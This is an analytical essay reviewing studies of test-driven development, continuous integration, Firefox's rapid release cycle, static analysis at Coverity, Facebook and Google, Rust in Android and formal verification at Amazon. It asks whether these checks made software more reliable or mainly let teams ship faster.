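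A bug in an app that nobody opens does very little harm, so counting failures across an app store would overstate the harm to users from the extra releases. But a bank's customers already use its app, so every additional change reaches them directly.

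## Did automated testing make software more reliable, or only faster to release?

Checking software has become much easier once before. Many teams used to test a program by hand, late in the project. Then they began writing tests as small programs that a computer could rerun at any time. In 2001 CruiseControl, the first server to build and test a project automatically, made this practice, known as continuous integration, practical. In 2016 Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues, in *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects*, found that at least 40% of 34,544 popular GitHub projects used it. The average run took about eight minutes. Automation made tests almost effortless to repeat, but people still had to write them, and AI has since made writing them much easier.

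### Writing the test first

Test-driven development is one way to make sure tests get written. The programmer writes a small test that fails, then writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats this every few minutes. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared four teams that worked this way, one at IBM and three at Microsoft, with four that didn't. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), each pair of teams worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew they would be part of a study.

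The test-first teams had fewer defects for the size of their code, by 39% for IBM's driver team, 62% for Windows, 76% for MSN and 91% for Visual Studio, according to figures reproduced in Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD*. The teams also took 15% to 35% longer. Heath's *Measuring TDD Effectiveness* applies these ranges to an imaginary project that would otherwise take 100 days and have 100 defects. Test-first adds 15 days and prevents 40 defects at the low end, and adds 35 days and prevents 90 at the high end. Either way, preventing each defect takes about three hours of extra work, which would usually be worthwhile, although the figure depends on Heath's assumed round number of one defect a day.

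These teams made their software more reliable by spending extra time, so their results are weak evidence of what firms do when checking gets cheaper. The study also counted defects found before release, some of which would never have reached users anyway. The teams were not randomly assigned, and a team willing to take up such a demanding habit may have been more careful to begin with.

Later controlled experiments and replications by Davide Fucci and colleagues found that test-driven development (TDD) had little effect on quality. Their results may differ from those at Microsoft and IBM partly because of the comparison group. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018) describes three experiments at offices of the security company F-Secure, in Helsinki, Kuala Lumpur and Oulu, and a fourth at Bittium. Participants in both groups wrote tests in small steps,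 but one group wrote them before the code and the other afterwards, which isolated the effect of the order. The researchers scored each program on the share of their own tests that it passed. The Microsoft and IBM comparisons may also have reflected differences in how many tests the teams wrote.

Even the order of writing tests and code may matter in some places. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) pools the F-Secure experiments and finds an average difference of 0.65 standard deviations in favour of test-first, a fairly large effect. But results varied so much between sites that the effect at a new site could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 1.7 standard deviations, and three sites are too few to explain the variation.

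### Running the tests on every change

Continuous integration is a closer parallel to AI checking because it made each extra check nearly free. Most of the research is on open-source projects that adopted Travis CI, a service that runs a project's tests on each proposed change.

Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues (*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, 2015) followed 246 projects for a year before and a year after the projects adopted continuous integration, allowing for differences in size, age, popularity and the number of core developers, who can merge changes. Hilton and colleagues compared how often projects released before and after adoption, and compared adopters with projects that never adopted. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (*The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, 2023) traced 162,653 pull requests in 87 projects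 from submission to release. Zhou, Ghaleb and Hassan (*Role of CI Adoption in Mobile App Success*, 2026) compared 172 Android projects before and after adoption.

| Study | Changes merged | Releases | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasilescu and colleagues | Up about 20% among core developers | Not measured | Bug reports up 18%, within the margin of error |
| Hilton and colleagues | No before-and-after figure | Up from 0.34 to 0.54 a month | Not measured |
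| Bernardo and colleagues | 3.4 times as many per release | No significant change | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up 72% | More frequent in some projects, less in others | No significant gain on Google Play |

More code got through in every study that counted it. The studies disagree about releases, and Hilton and colleagues' figures give one reason to doubt that continuous integration doubled the release rate. Projects that adopted it released 0.54 times a month, compared with 0.24 for those that didn't, but the adopters were already releasing 0.34 times a month before they adopted it. A third of the gap was therefore there from the start. Some of the rest may be ordinary growth, since the before-and-after comparison has no matched group of projects.

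Bernardo and colleagues found that after projects adopted continuous integration, merged changes reached users faster in only 51.3% of them. Yet 77% of the developers they surveyed agreed that continuous integration shortens delivery. At Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, the typical wait for a merged change rose from 120 to 184 days after adoption. Developers there said the longer wait had nothing to do with continuous integration, because Rails sets its own release schedule. Projects like these put the extra changes into larger releases. If each change carried the same risk as before, a release with 3.4 times as many changes would be much more likely to fail. The change failure rate, which counts releases, would then get worse even though the average change was no riskier.

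There is less evidence on reliability than on speed. Only 42 of Vasilescu and colleagues' projects labelled their bugs consistently enough for the researchers to count them. Users of those projects reported about one bug a month on average, and the researchers found no significant change after adoption. They estimated an 18% rise, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 76% rise.

The size of the offset depends on where in that range the true change in bug reports lies. Suppose that bug reports would otherwise rise in line with the number of changes merged. If reports stayed flat while merged changes grew by 20%, each change became about 17% less likely to cause a report, and the projects used the whole gain to merge more changes, an offset of 100%. If reports fell by 21%, the offset was about 40%. If reports rose by 18%, each change was about as risky as before, so there was hardly any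 gain to use up. The researchers fairly concluded that productivity grew without an observable loss of quality, but the data can't show that users gained anything.

Core developers, meanwhile, reported 48% more bugs after adoption. Vasilescu and colleagues take this to mean that the teams were finding more of the existing bugs, but the teams may also have been creating more.

Developers used part of the gain from automated testing to do less checking by hand. Bernardo and colleagues cite research by Cassee and others, which found that after projects adopted continuous integration, discussion of pull requests fell considerably while developers changed their code during review about as much as before. This seems to have saved real effort, since the lost discussion had apparently not been leading to many changes. One developer in Bernardo and colleagues' survey said that a strong test suite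 sometimes let people skip manual testing of a simple fix. Another, who worked on the charting project Bokeh, said major releases used to take months of planning because too few people were available to run the tests. With continuous integration, the project could release new versions twice a month.

### Confidence, earned or not

Projects that adopt continuous integration differ from those that don't, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Vasilescu and colleagues note that some may adopt it because they are suddenly popular or already care a lot about quality. In *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023) tried to account for such differences with a causal diagram, which maps which factors influence which. They based the first version on 39 earlier studies, tested it against a year of data from 74 projects with continuous integration and 74 without,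 and redrew the links that did not fit. In the final version, continuous integration reduces bug reports, partly by prompting more discussion and more frequent commits. A project's age affects both its testing and its bug reports, so a comparison that ignores age can mislead.

The method can show that two things are related after allowing for others, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is. The simple difference in bug reports between the two groups was negligible. Several diagrams could fit the same data, so the direction of some arrows depends on the earlier literature.

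Soares and colleagues' diagram also contains a link for overconfidence. They suggest that developers who trust the automated checks may pay less attention to detail, which would raise the number of bugs. This is risk compensation. They could not measure it, so the link is a conjecture.

Surveys show that confidence is a large part of the appeal of continuous integration. Of the developers who used it in Hilton and colleagues' survey, 88% said it made them less worried about breaking the build, and 80% said it helped them catch bugs earlier. In Bernardo and colleagues' survey, developers most often attributed faster delivery to greater confidence in the quality of the code. That confidence is useful if the tests justify it, but some don't. One developer told Hilton and colleagues: "In 4 years our tests have yet to catch a single bug." *Continuous Integration Theater* (2019) looked at projects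 that had set up continuous integration without the habits that make it useful. Developers in about 60% of the 1,270 projects it covered merged their work infrequently.

How a team uses the tests may matter more than whether it has them. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) studied 90 open-source projects over two years and found fewer bug reports where a larger share of the automated runs passed. But projects that took longer to repair a broken build also had fewer bug reports, and slow repairs probably don't prevent bugs. Less active projects may have fewer users to report bugs and less reason to hurry repairs.

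Companies may not get the same results as open-source projects. *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (2017) compared open-source projects with a company's own. After adopting continuous integration, the open-source developers resolved significantly more bugs and other issues and committed code more often. The company's developers showed neither increase, although the company had expected the same benefits. One possible reason is that popular open-source projects receive many contributions from strangers, which somebody must check before merging, while a company team that already trusts its members has fewer changes waiting to be checked.

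### Firefox's six-week cycle

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks, when a traditional cycle for software companies was 18 months. After the first on-time release, Mozilla said on its blog that small, frequent releases improve quality and get features to users faster. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues tested this in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* by comparing versions from before and after the switch. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. However, the new versions crashed sooner after users started them.

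This evidence suggests that Mozilla released software much faster and that reliability fell modestly, or perhaps not at all. Crashes that come earlier in a session are annoying, but they don't show that the total number of crashes rose. The comparison also covers one product in a period when websites, computers and rival browsers were all changing.

Mozilla chose to release Firefox faster, and cheaper tests played a smaller part in that than in the continuous-integration studies. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) covers 312,502 runs of 1,547 system tests from 2006 to 2012. People ran most of those tests by hand. With six weeks per release, testers could not cover everything each time, so they focused on the riskiest features and on faults likely to break things that used to work. This is partly sensible, because a six-week release changes less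 than an 18-month one. But a small change can break a distant part of the program, and a narrower set of tests is less likely to catch that.

The shorter cycle affected repairs too. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, cites earlier evidence that teams on rapid cycles fix bugs faster but fix a smaller proportion of those reported. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, by da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), measured how long finished Firefox repairs took to reach users. Mozilla gave priority to the backlog of finished repairs under the long cycle, but favoured repairs finished during the current cycle under the short one. The paper concludes that rapid releases may not be a "silver bullet" for getting repairs to users quickly. The average repair time can therefore improve while users affected by older bugs keep waiting.

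Automation still mattered for the switch to rapid releases. A longer version of the Firefox study, *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015), reports that the switch required a stable, heavily automated release process, while coding itself changed little.

### Does test coverage predict escaped faults?

If more testing means fewer failures for users, projects with higher coverage, the usual measure of how much code the tests run, should have fewer bugs after release. In experiments, coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests can catch, but not very strongly. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes work by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found a low to moderate correlation when they compared sets with the same number of tests. Some of the apparent benefit of coverage therefore comes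 from having more tests.

The relationship nearly disappears for bugs reported after release. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of these bugs in 100 open-source Java projects, even after adjusting the bug count for the size or complexity of the code. Projects with a high ratio of coverage to complexity did have fewer bugs, but a simple program scores well on that ratio even with mediocre tests, and would probably have fewer bugs anyway.

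There are at least three possible reasons why tests catch bugs in experiments but don't seem to reduce them in the field. Coverage may be too crude a measure of testing, as Meta's experience with generated tests suggests. Teams may also write more tests for code that is difficult or heavily used, which would hide a real benefit. Or teams with good tests may ship more changes, and riskier ones, until their users see about as many bugs as before. We can't distinguish these explanations by comparing different projects at one moment, and the researchers did not set out to measure release speed or how risky the changes were.

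Size also distorts comparisons within a single product. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) gives the example of two files with 50% coverage each, one with 1,000 lines and the other with 100. The longer file will probably have more defects, so comparing raw defect counts with coverage partly measures file length.

### Brakes on a fast car

Practitioners often say that safeguards exist to allow speed. On the blog of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Brikman (2016) compares software teams to drivers on a highway, who can go fast only because their cars have brakes, seat belts and airbags. He likens continuous integration to the brakes, because it stops faulty code before it reaches users. Another safeguard he describes is the feature toggle, a switch that keeps new code inactive until somebody turns it on. He thinks that teams who skip tests to save time end up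 slower, since an hour saved can lead to five hours of hunting for a bug later.

On this view, a team that uses all the extra safety from its tests to release faster is using them as intended. As Brikman says, better tests can save time. Users may still see no fewer failures, because the team can use the time it saves on hunting bugs to make more changes.

Brikman interviewed developers at successful start-ups, including Google, Stripe and GitHub, for a book, and their answers suggest that teams don't treat all their code this way. They left some code untested, especially early on, but nearly all of them named a few parts that could not be allowed to break, typically payments, security and data storage, and had tested those heavily from the first day. So the offset could be close to zero for a company's payment code and close to 100% for its settings page, and a company-wide average would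 not describe either one.

The mathematician John D. Cook compared programmers to the Munich taxi drivers. He wondered whether programmers with fewer automatic safeguards write more tests out of fear, and suggested that people tend to offset part of any gain in safety, but perhaps not all of it, by taking more risks. He offered no data. A reader of his blog pointed out that the Munich taxis' accidents fell sharply in the fourth year, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records.

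### Were fast teams also stable teams?

The strongest claim for automated testing before 2024 came from the annual surveys behind DORA's delivery measures. Thousands of professionals described how their teams worked, and the teams that released often tended to report lower change failure rates. Many managers concluded that releasing faster makes software more stable. Harvey's argument that speed and stability are not trade-offs is based on the same pattern.

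The survey results are compatible with the opposite conclusion. Hurrying could make both a strong team and a weak one less careful.

| Team | Changes a month | Share that fail | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, normal pace | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Strong, hurrying | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Weak, normal pace | 20 | 12% | 2.4 |
| Weak, hurrying | 30 | 14% | 4.2 |

A survey in either period would find that the faster team had the lower failure rate, but hurrying raised both teams' failure rates and roughly doubled their monthly failures. The strong team is faster and more stable because it has better engineers, simpler systems or more money, none of which comes from releasing more often.

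Zhou and colleagues compared Android projects with one another and also followed some of them as they adopted continuous integration. Among 442 projects that used continuous integration and labelled their bugs, the best-performing group typically went 8 days between releases and had 0.23 reported bugs per thousand lines of code. The worst-performing group went 32 days and had 2.73 bugs, about twelve times as many. Apps with continuous integration also had five times as many downloads as apps without it. But when the researchers followed 172 projects through adoption, developers made 59% more commits and merged 72% more pull requests, while each pull request took longer to merge and the apps' figures on Google Play showed no significant improvement. Most of the advantage in the first comparison therefore probably came from the kind of project that adopts good tools.

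The surveys show that plenty of teams release often and keep their releases stable, which counts against the belief that a team must choose between the two. They don't show what happens to a given team when it speeds up. Firefox is a better guide to that, because the same organisation built the same product at both speeds. After the change, its post-release bugs did not become significantly more common, but they did not clearly become rarer either.

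## What did firms gain from static analysis and safer languages?

Developers can usually ignore a static analyser's warning if they are busy or don't believe it, whereas a failing test usually blocks the change. Firms have been buying static analysers for more than twenty years, so there is a long record of what happens when a check is cheap and optional.

### How an analyser finds a defect

Programs that do several things at once use locks to keep two parts from changing the same data at the same time, and code that takes a lock has to release it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) explains how Coverity, a commercial analyser, can check this rule. Coverity follows the possible routes through the code and warns if it finds one that takes a lock and never releases it.

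Other faults involve several functions. Infer, an analyser that Facebook (now Meta) uses, found one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One line called a function to get a time, and a later line used the result. In some circumstances the function returned nothing, which would crash the program. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) explains that Infer writes a short summary of each function, such as "this may return nothing", and consults it wherever other code calls that function. When a developer edits one function, Infer has little else to reanalyse. It can check a change to an app with millions of lines of code in about 15 minutes.

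An analyser will also warn about faults that can't occur, because it can't always tell that a path through the code is impossible. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms, since most code is fine. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 functions, 10 of which have a fault. It flags all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes about 20 warnings, half of them false. If the team improves until only 5 functions have a fault, about two-thirds of the warnings will be false, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

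Bessey and colleagues found that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily caused problems. People stopped trusting the tool, so they dismissed real but complicated bugs as false alarms, which made them trust it even less. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% and gave up some kinds of analysis to reach it. For years it didn't report concurrency errors (faults in how simultaneous tasks interact) because many customers couldn't follow the explanations.

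### Why people left the warnings alone

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, most at one large company. All 20 thought the tools were worth using. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adjust, and 15 that they interrupted their work. Fourteen complained about the output, including false alarms and the number of warnings. The sample is small, and because it leaves out people who had never tried an analyser, it probably understates how many developers didn't know about the tools.

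A manager whose bonus depends on reported errors falling has little reason to want a better checker. One Coverity customer had a version that found about 2,400 errors, and its developers fixed roughly 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded, and the new version reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone his team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors, though the code was no worse than before the upgrade.

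Some customers therefore never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade shortly before a release, which Bessey and colleagues saw most often at companies that used the tool to decide whether a release could go out. These companies relied on the tool most, and they turned down better checking when it would have been most useful.

Customers with more than about 1,000 warnings usually recorded the old ones and fixed only new ones. This is sensible, because code that nobody has touched for years has mostly worked in use, and a repair can break it.

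### The same analyser at a different time of day

Facebook first ran Infer once a night over all the code for its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for review and to post its warnings as comments next to the code. Developers fixed more than 70% of them. Facebook had given a figure of about 80% in an earlier post. According to Distefano and colleagues, developers explained that a warning from the overnight list forced them to drop what they were doing and reconstruct an old problem, often in code they no longer worked on. During review, they said, they were already thinking about the code.

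The timing may not explain the whole difference. The overnight warnings were about code that testers and users had already run, so many of the faults may not have mattered much. The warnings at review covered only faults that the new change would introduce. Still, a better mix of bugs alone is unlikely to explain a jump from almost zero to 70%.

The number of failures an analyser prevents depends on the share of faults it flags multiplied by the share of those that people fix. If the team in the earlier example, with 10 failures a month, uses a tool that flags half of the faults behind them, and developers fix 70% of what it flags, the number falls to 6.5. If the developers ignore the warnings, the team still has 10 failures, even if the tool flags every fault.

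Infer also helped Facebook make a risky change to its Android app. In 2016 the engineers behind News Feed, the app's main screen, wanted part of the app to do several things at once instead of one at a time. This makes an app smoother, but it can create data races, in which two tasks use the same piece of data at once and at least one changes it. Hundreds of classes had been written on the assumption that tasks would never share data in this way. Infer's new race detector led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. One of the engineers said that without Infer the conversion "would not have been tenable".

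The conversion made scrolling smoother. Over that year, Facebook saw only three data races in the Android app that Infer had missed, all because of errors in the detector's own code. But code that does one thing at a time has no data races, so the checker's main benefit here was a faster app, with reliability roughly unchanged.

### Making somebody answer for a warning

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java. In 2006 the company put the results of a nightly run on a dashboard, which few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. The third attempt showed warnings during code review, as Facebook later did, but engineers lost trust in the tool because of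 false alarms, and Google dropped it in 2011.

Few of the warnings had mattered in practice. In *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world*, Haldar summarises Google's explanation that code there also had to pass review, tests and a staged release, which had already stopped most of the serious faults. At a firm with so many other checks, an analyser mostly finds the same bugs sooner, which saves engineers time but may make little noticeable difference to users.

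Google's next system, Tricorder, shows the results of many analysers during review. Its designers counted a warning as a false alarm whenever the developer did nothing about it, even if the tool was right. By this definition, up to 10% of an analyser's warnings may be false alarms, a limit Sadowski and colleagues admit was somewhat arbitrary. Each warning has a "Please fix" button for the reviewer and a "Not useful" button for anyone who disagrees. Clicking "Not useful" files a bug report with the team that owns the analyser. If too many people click it, the Tricorder team switches the analyser off until its owners improve it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

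Developers kept complaining about one analyser's check on a text-formatting function. The warnings were correct, because the developers were using placeholders that the function didn't support, but they couldn't tell that from the message. The complaints stopped after the owners rewrote it. Under the older arrangement, the developers would probably have kept ignoring the check.

This means the author of a change has to deal with the comments, because reviewers usually withhold approval until then, and the owner of an analyser has to make its warnings worth reading.

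Google's strictest checks are compiler errors, which stop source code from being turned into a program that can run. Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings, so the company turned the most reliable ones into errors. The team that adds such a check must first fix every existing case across Google's code, sending small patches to the teams concerned. Sadowski and colleagues describe this as taking responsibility for fixing bugs as well as finding them. Developers judged 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already merged. However, a check can become a compiler error only if it never stops correct code, and many serious faults are too subtle for such checks to catch.

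A list of warnings can still be useful if someone is responsible for reviewing it. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, sends its least certain findings to security engineers, who search them when they review a project. For new changes, it either comments on the change itself or alerts a security engineer on duty, who can block it. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected.

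AI agents could help with this problem because they don't get bored of warnings, but they may also act on the false ones. Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, warns that an agent told to fix a problem that doesn't exist can introduce a real bug. The company says users judged only 3.2% of the 137 million warnings they gave feedback on in 2025 to be false, though this is the vendor's own count and leaves out warnings that nobody looked at. Even at that rate, an agent that acted on all 137 million would have made more than four million changes to correct code.

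### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Veracode, which scans other firms' software for security holes, publishes the best data on warnings that firms pay for and then don't fix. It uses the term security debt for flaws that stay open for more than a year. The average time to fix a flaw was 252 days in the 2025 edition of its *State of Software Security* report, up from 171 five years earlier, according to Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt*. The table adds figures from Veracode (2024) and from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which covers 1.6 million applications.

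| Edition | Organisations with security debt | Applications with security debt | Time to fix half of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 71% | 42% | |
| 2025 | 74% | 42% | 252 days |
| 2026 | 82% | 49% | 243 days |

In the 2026 data, 42% of flaws were still open after a year and 10% after five years. The share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%. Cyentia analysed the scans, and its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) concludes that detection improves a little each year while the capacity to fix flaws hardly changes.

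Extra warnings can still make users safer when the backlog grows. Suppose a firm's scanner finds 50 flaws a month and the firm fixes 10% of its open flaws each month, about the typical rate in Veracode's data. The backlog settles at 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. If a better scanner finds 100 flaws a month, the backlog grows to 1,000, but the firm ends up fixing 100 a month instead of 50. But if the firm's developers have time for only 50 repairs a month however many flaws they know about, the backlog grows by 50 every month, and the better scanner can only help the firm choose which flaws to fix.

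Real firms are probably somewhere in between. Veracode names wider scanning as one cause of the increase, along with faster releases and more complicated software. It also sells tools for fixing flaws, and its figures don't show how much of the code AI wrote. It did clean the data carefully. When a developer scanned the wrong files, the next correct scan marked thousands of "flaws" as fixed. Veracode removed the 0.01% of scans that accounted for more than a tenth of all apparent repairs.

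The backlog is worst in code that firms took from elsewhere, mostly open-source libraries. This code contains about two-thirds of the most dangerous old flaws, and firms take 358 days to fix half of the flaws in it. Nobody at the firm wrote the library, and installing a newer version can break the firm's own program. Leaving these flaws open has become more dangerous because AI has made it cheaper for attackers to find them.

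### A check that nobody can postpone

Much of Android, Google's phone operating system, is written in C and C++. These languages let a program write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after releasing it. Attackers can use such memory-safety flaws to take over a device. Rust prevents most of these flaws because its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each block of memory and rejects code that breaks the ownership rules.

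*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports, from Google's own figures, that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70%. A share can fall merely because other flaws become more common, but the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

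Google also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers rolled back medium and large C++ changes about four times as often as Rust changes of those sizes.

This is the clearest case in which checking made software both more reliable and faster to ship, and the offset formula shows why. If review is our team's only bottleneck, 25% less review time lets it ship 133 changes a month instead of 100. If its failure rate also falls by a factor of four, from 10% to 2.5%, it will have 3.3 failures a month instead of 10. At 100 changes it would have 2.5, so the extra changes cancel only about 11% of the reduction. The team would have to ship four times as many changes to get back to 10 failures a month.

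Development is faster because a developer sees a compiler error within moments of writing the code, before a colleague has spent time reading it. Reviewers also have fewer memory errors to look for. Avoiding rollbacks is especially helpful, because they involve other teams and often lead to new procedures that slow everyone down.

A manager in a hurry can also skip an analyser's upgrade or leave a warning for next month, but can't put off Rust's checks, because code that doesn't compile can't ship. Programmers can get around some of Rust's rules by marking a block of code as "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and Google reviews them with extra care.

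The largest figure in Google's report calls for the most caution. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is very little to go on, but even with four or five more, the Rust rate would still be about a thousand times lower. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is newer, while people have hunted for flaws in the C++ code for many years. If they have found only one in a hundred of the Rust flaws, the true gap is about fiftyfold, which would still be very large.

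### Were the Rust teams simply better?

Engineers who volunteer for a new language may be more skilled or careful than their colleagues. Google compared only changes by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it didn't publish a comparison of the same people's work in each. If Rust's advantage came from early adopters, it should have shrunk as ordinary teams joined, but Rust's rollback rate kept falling even as the amount of new Rust code overtook new C++.

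The age of the code is harder to rule out as an explanation. A Rust change usually touches code written in the last few years, while a C++ change may alter a component written before most of the team joined. Changes to old code probably go wrong more often in any language, and matching changes by size doesn't correct for this. So some of the fourfold difference in rollbacks is probably due to newer code rather than Rust.

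Google's measurements also start when a developer submits a change. They leave out time spent learning Rust and getting code to compile, so the overall gain in speed may be smaller than the gain measured in review.

The fall in vulnerabilities is better evidence, because it covers all of Android. Moving the best engineers to Rust would not by itself have removed three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws. Other defences and the gradual discovery of the worst flaws in the old code probably also helped.

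The total number of Android flaws has not stayed low. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 fixes in one month, and *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) counts 85 more in December. These figures count fixes without separating them by cause, and they may be high because people are finding more flaws with AI. But if even a fifth of November's flaws were memory-safety flaws, that would be 40 in one month, close to the memory-safety total for all of 2024.

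Android's other protections against memory errors, such as sandboxes that confine each program, slow the system down. Vander Stoep suggests that as the code gets safer, Google could perhaps regain some of that lost performance. The one Rust vulnerability, an overflow in an image library that Google caught before release, is a reason to be careful about relaxing those protections. Attackers couldn't have exploited it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with guard zones and turned the overflow into a crash.

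## What have firms done with mathematical proof of their code?

Formal verification can rule out many more kinds of error than Rust's compiler, which mainly prevents the misuse of memory. A firm that has proved that a program meets its specification has little reason to worry about coding errors in it, so what the firm does next is a good test of how firms use better checking. Few firms have paid for proofs, and some of the fullest accounts come from Amazon and the aircraft industry.

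### What a proof used to cost

Proof is expensive mostly because someone has to explain to a computer why correct code is correct. A post on the website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives a small example. A program finds the whole-number square root of N by starting with r at 0 and adding 1 while (r + 1)² is no more than N. At the end, r² should be at most N, and (r + 1)² should be more than N. The program is correct, but the verifier can't confirm this until the programmer adds a line stating that r² is at most N on every pass through the loop. Large programs need thousands of such lines, and few programmers have learned to write them.

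CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that it translates programs correctly. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4, the operating system kernel whose proof took 20 person-years. The ratio for the paper's own project at Amazon was 5 to 1, partly because Dafny, the language used, automates many proof steps. All the projects in this section date from before AI made proofs much cheaper to write. Before then, it made sense for a firm to prove only a small piece of code whose failure would be very expensive.

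### Bolder designs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, began in 2011 with model checking, a method related to proof that takes less work. An engineer writes a model of a design in a few hundred lines of a precise notation called TLA+. A program then explores every state the model can reach, including those caused by crashes and lost messages, looking for one that breaks a rule such as "the system never loses saved data". This gives near-certainty about the design but none about the code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that when colleagues asked how they could know that the code matched the design, the answer was that they couldn't.

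By then seven teams were using TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. New users typically got useful results within two or three weeks. The bug in the DynamoDB database that had survived reviews and testing could have lost customers' data, and triggering it took at least 35 steps. Another team had found a bug after months of testing and had already designed and reviewed a fix. The model checker found the same bug in seconds, then showed that the fix didn't work.

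Some of the gain went to reliability, but Amazon's engineers also used the checker to make their systems faster. They removed locks and relaxed rules about message order, which Newcombe and colleagues say they "would not have dared to do" without it. An engineer on the S3 storage service tested new features and optimisations on her model, and the checker quickly showed that some would have introduced bugs. Without it, the team might have shipped those bugs or, more probably, kept the design as it was.

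*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes the same habit ten years later. Engineers modelled how the Aurora database makes a transaction permanent and found a way to do it in one and a half network round trips instead of two. Model checking also gave the S3 team confidence to make risky optimisations while changing the service so that customers always see their latest data. Brooker and Desai say such checks let cautious engineers be bolder "without increasing risk".

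Taken literally, that means an offset of 100%, because the whole gain goes into bolder work and the risk stays the same. The checker also caught bugs in existing designs, which suggests that the true figure was lower. Nobody can calculate it, because none of Amazon's papers compares the number of failures before and after.

A very strong check is unlikely to backfire badly, though. Suppose each optimisation has a 5% chance of causing an outage, so a team never attempts one. If model checking cuts the chance to 0.1% and the team then makes 20 optimisations, it should expect 0.02 outages. That is more than the zero it had before, but users get 20 improvements for about a one-in-fifty chance of an outage. A weaker check that cut the chance to 2% might lead the team to make the same 20 changes, with an expected 0.4 outages.

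These numbers cover only failures that a model checker can detect. Sometimes a server slows briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows it further. The service can stay down even though every part follows its specification. Brooker and Desai call such failures, where a system can't recover without help, one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. A team that becomes bolder because its model passed every check is still as exposed to them as before. Amazon studies these failures mainly with simulations.

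### Proving the permission engine

Every request to an Amazon cloud service goes through a program that decides whether to allow it. More than 200 services use this program, over a billion times a second. Chakarov and colleagues report that after about a decade, the team was finding it hard to convince itself that complex changes, including optimisations, were safe to release. In 2019 Amazon decided it needed more assurance so that it could change the engine quickly.

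The team wrote a specification of what the old engine did, then wrote a new engine and proved that it matches the specification. For example, a customer's rule might apply to all files matching photo-*.jpg. The specification defines this kind of matching in about ten readable lines, but running it directly could take time exponential in the length of the text. The fast version is 220 lines, half of them written for the verifier, and its running time grows with the square of the length. Because of the proof, engineers can rely on the ten-line definition to know what the fast version does.

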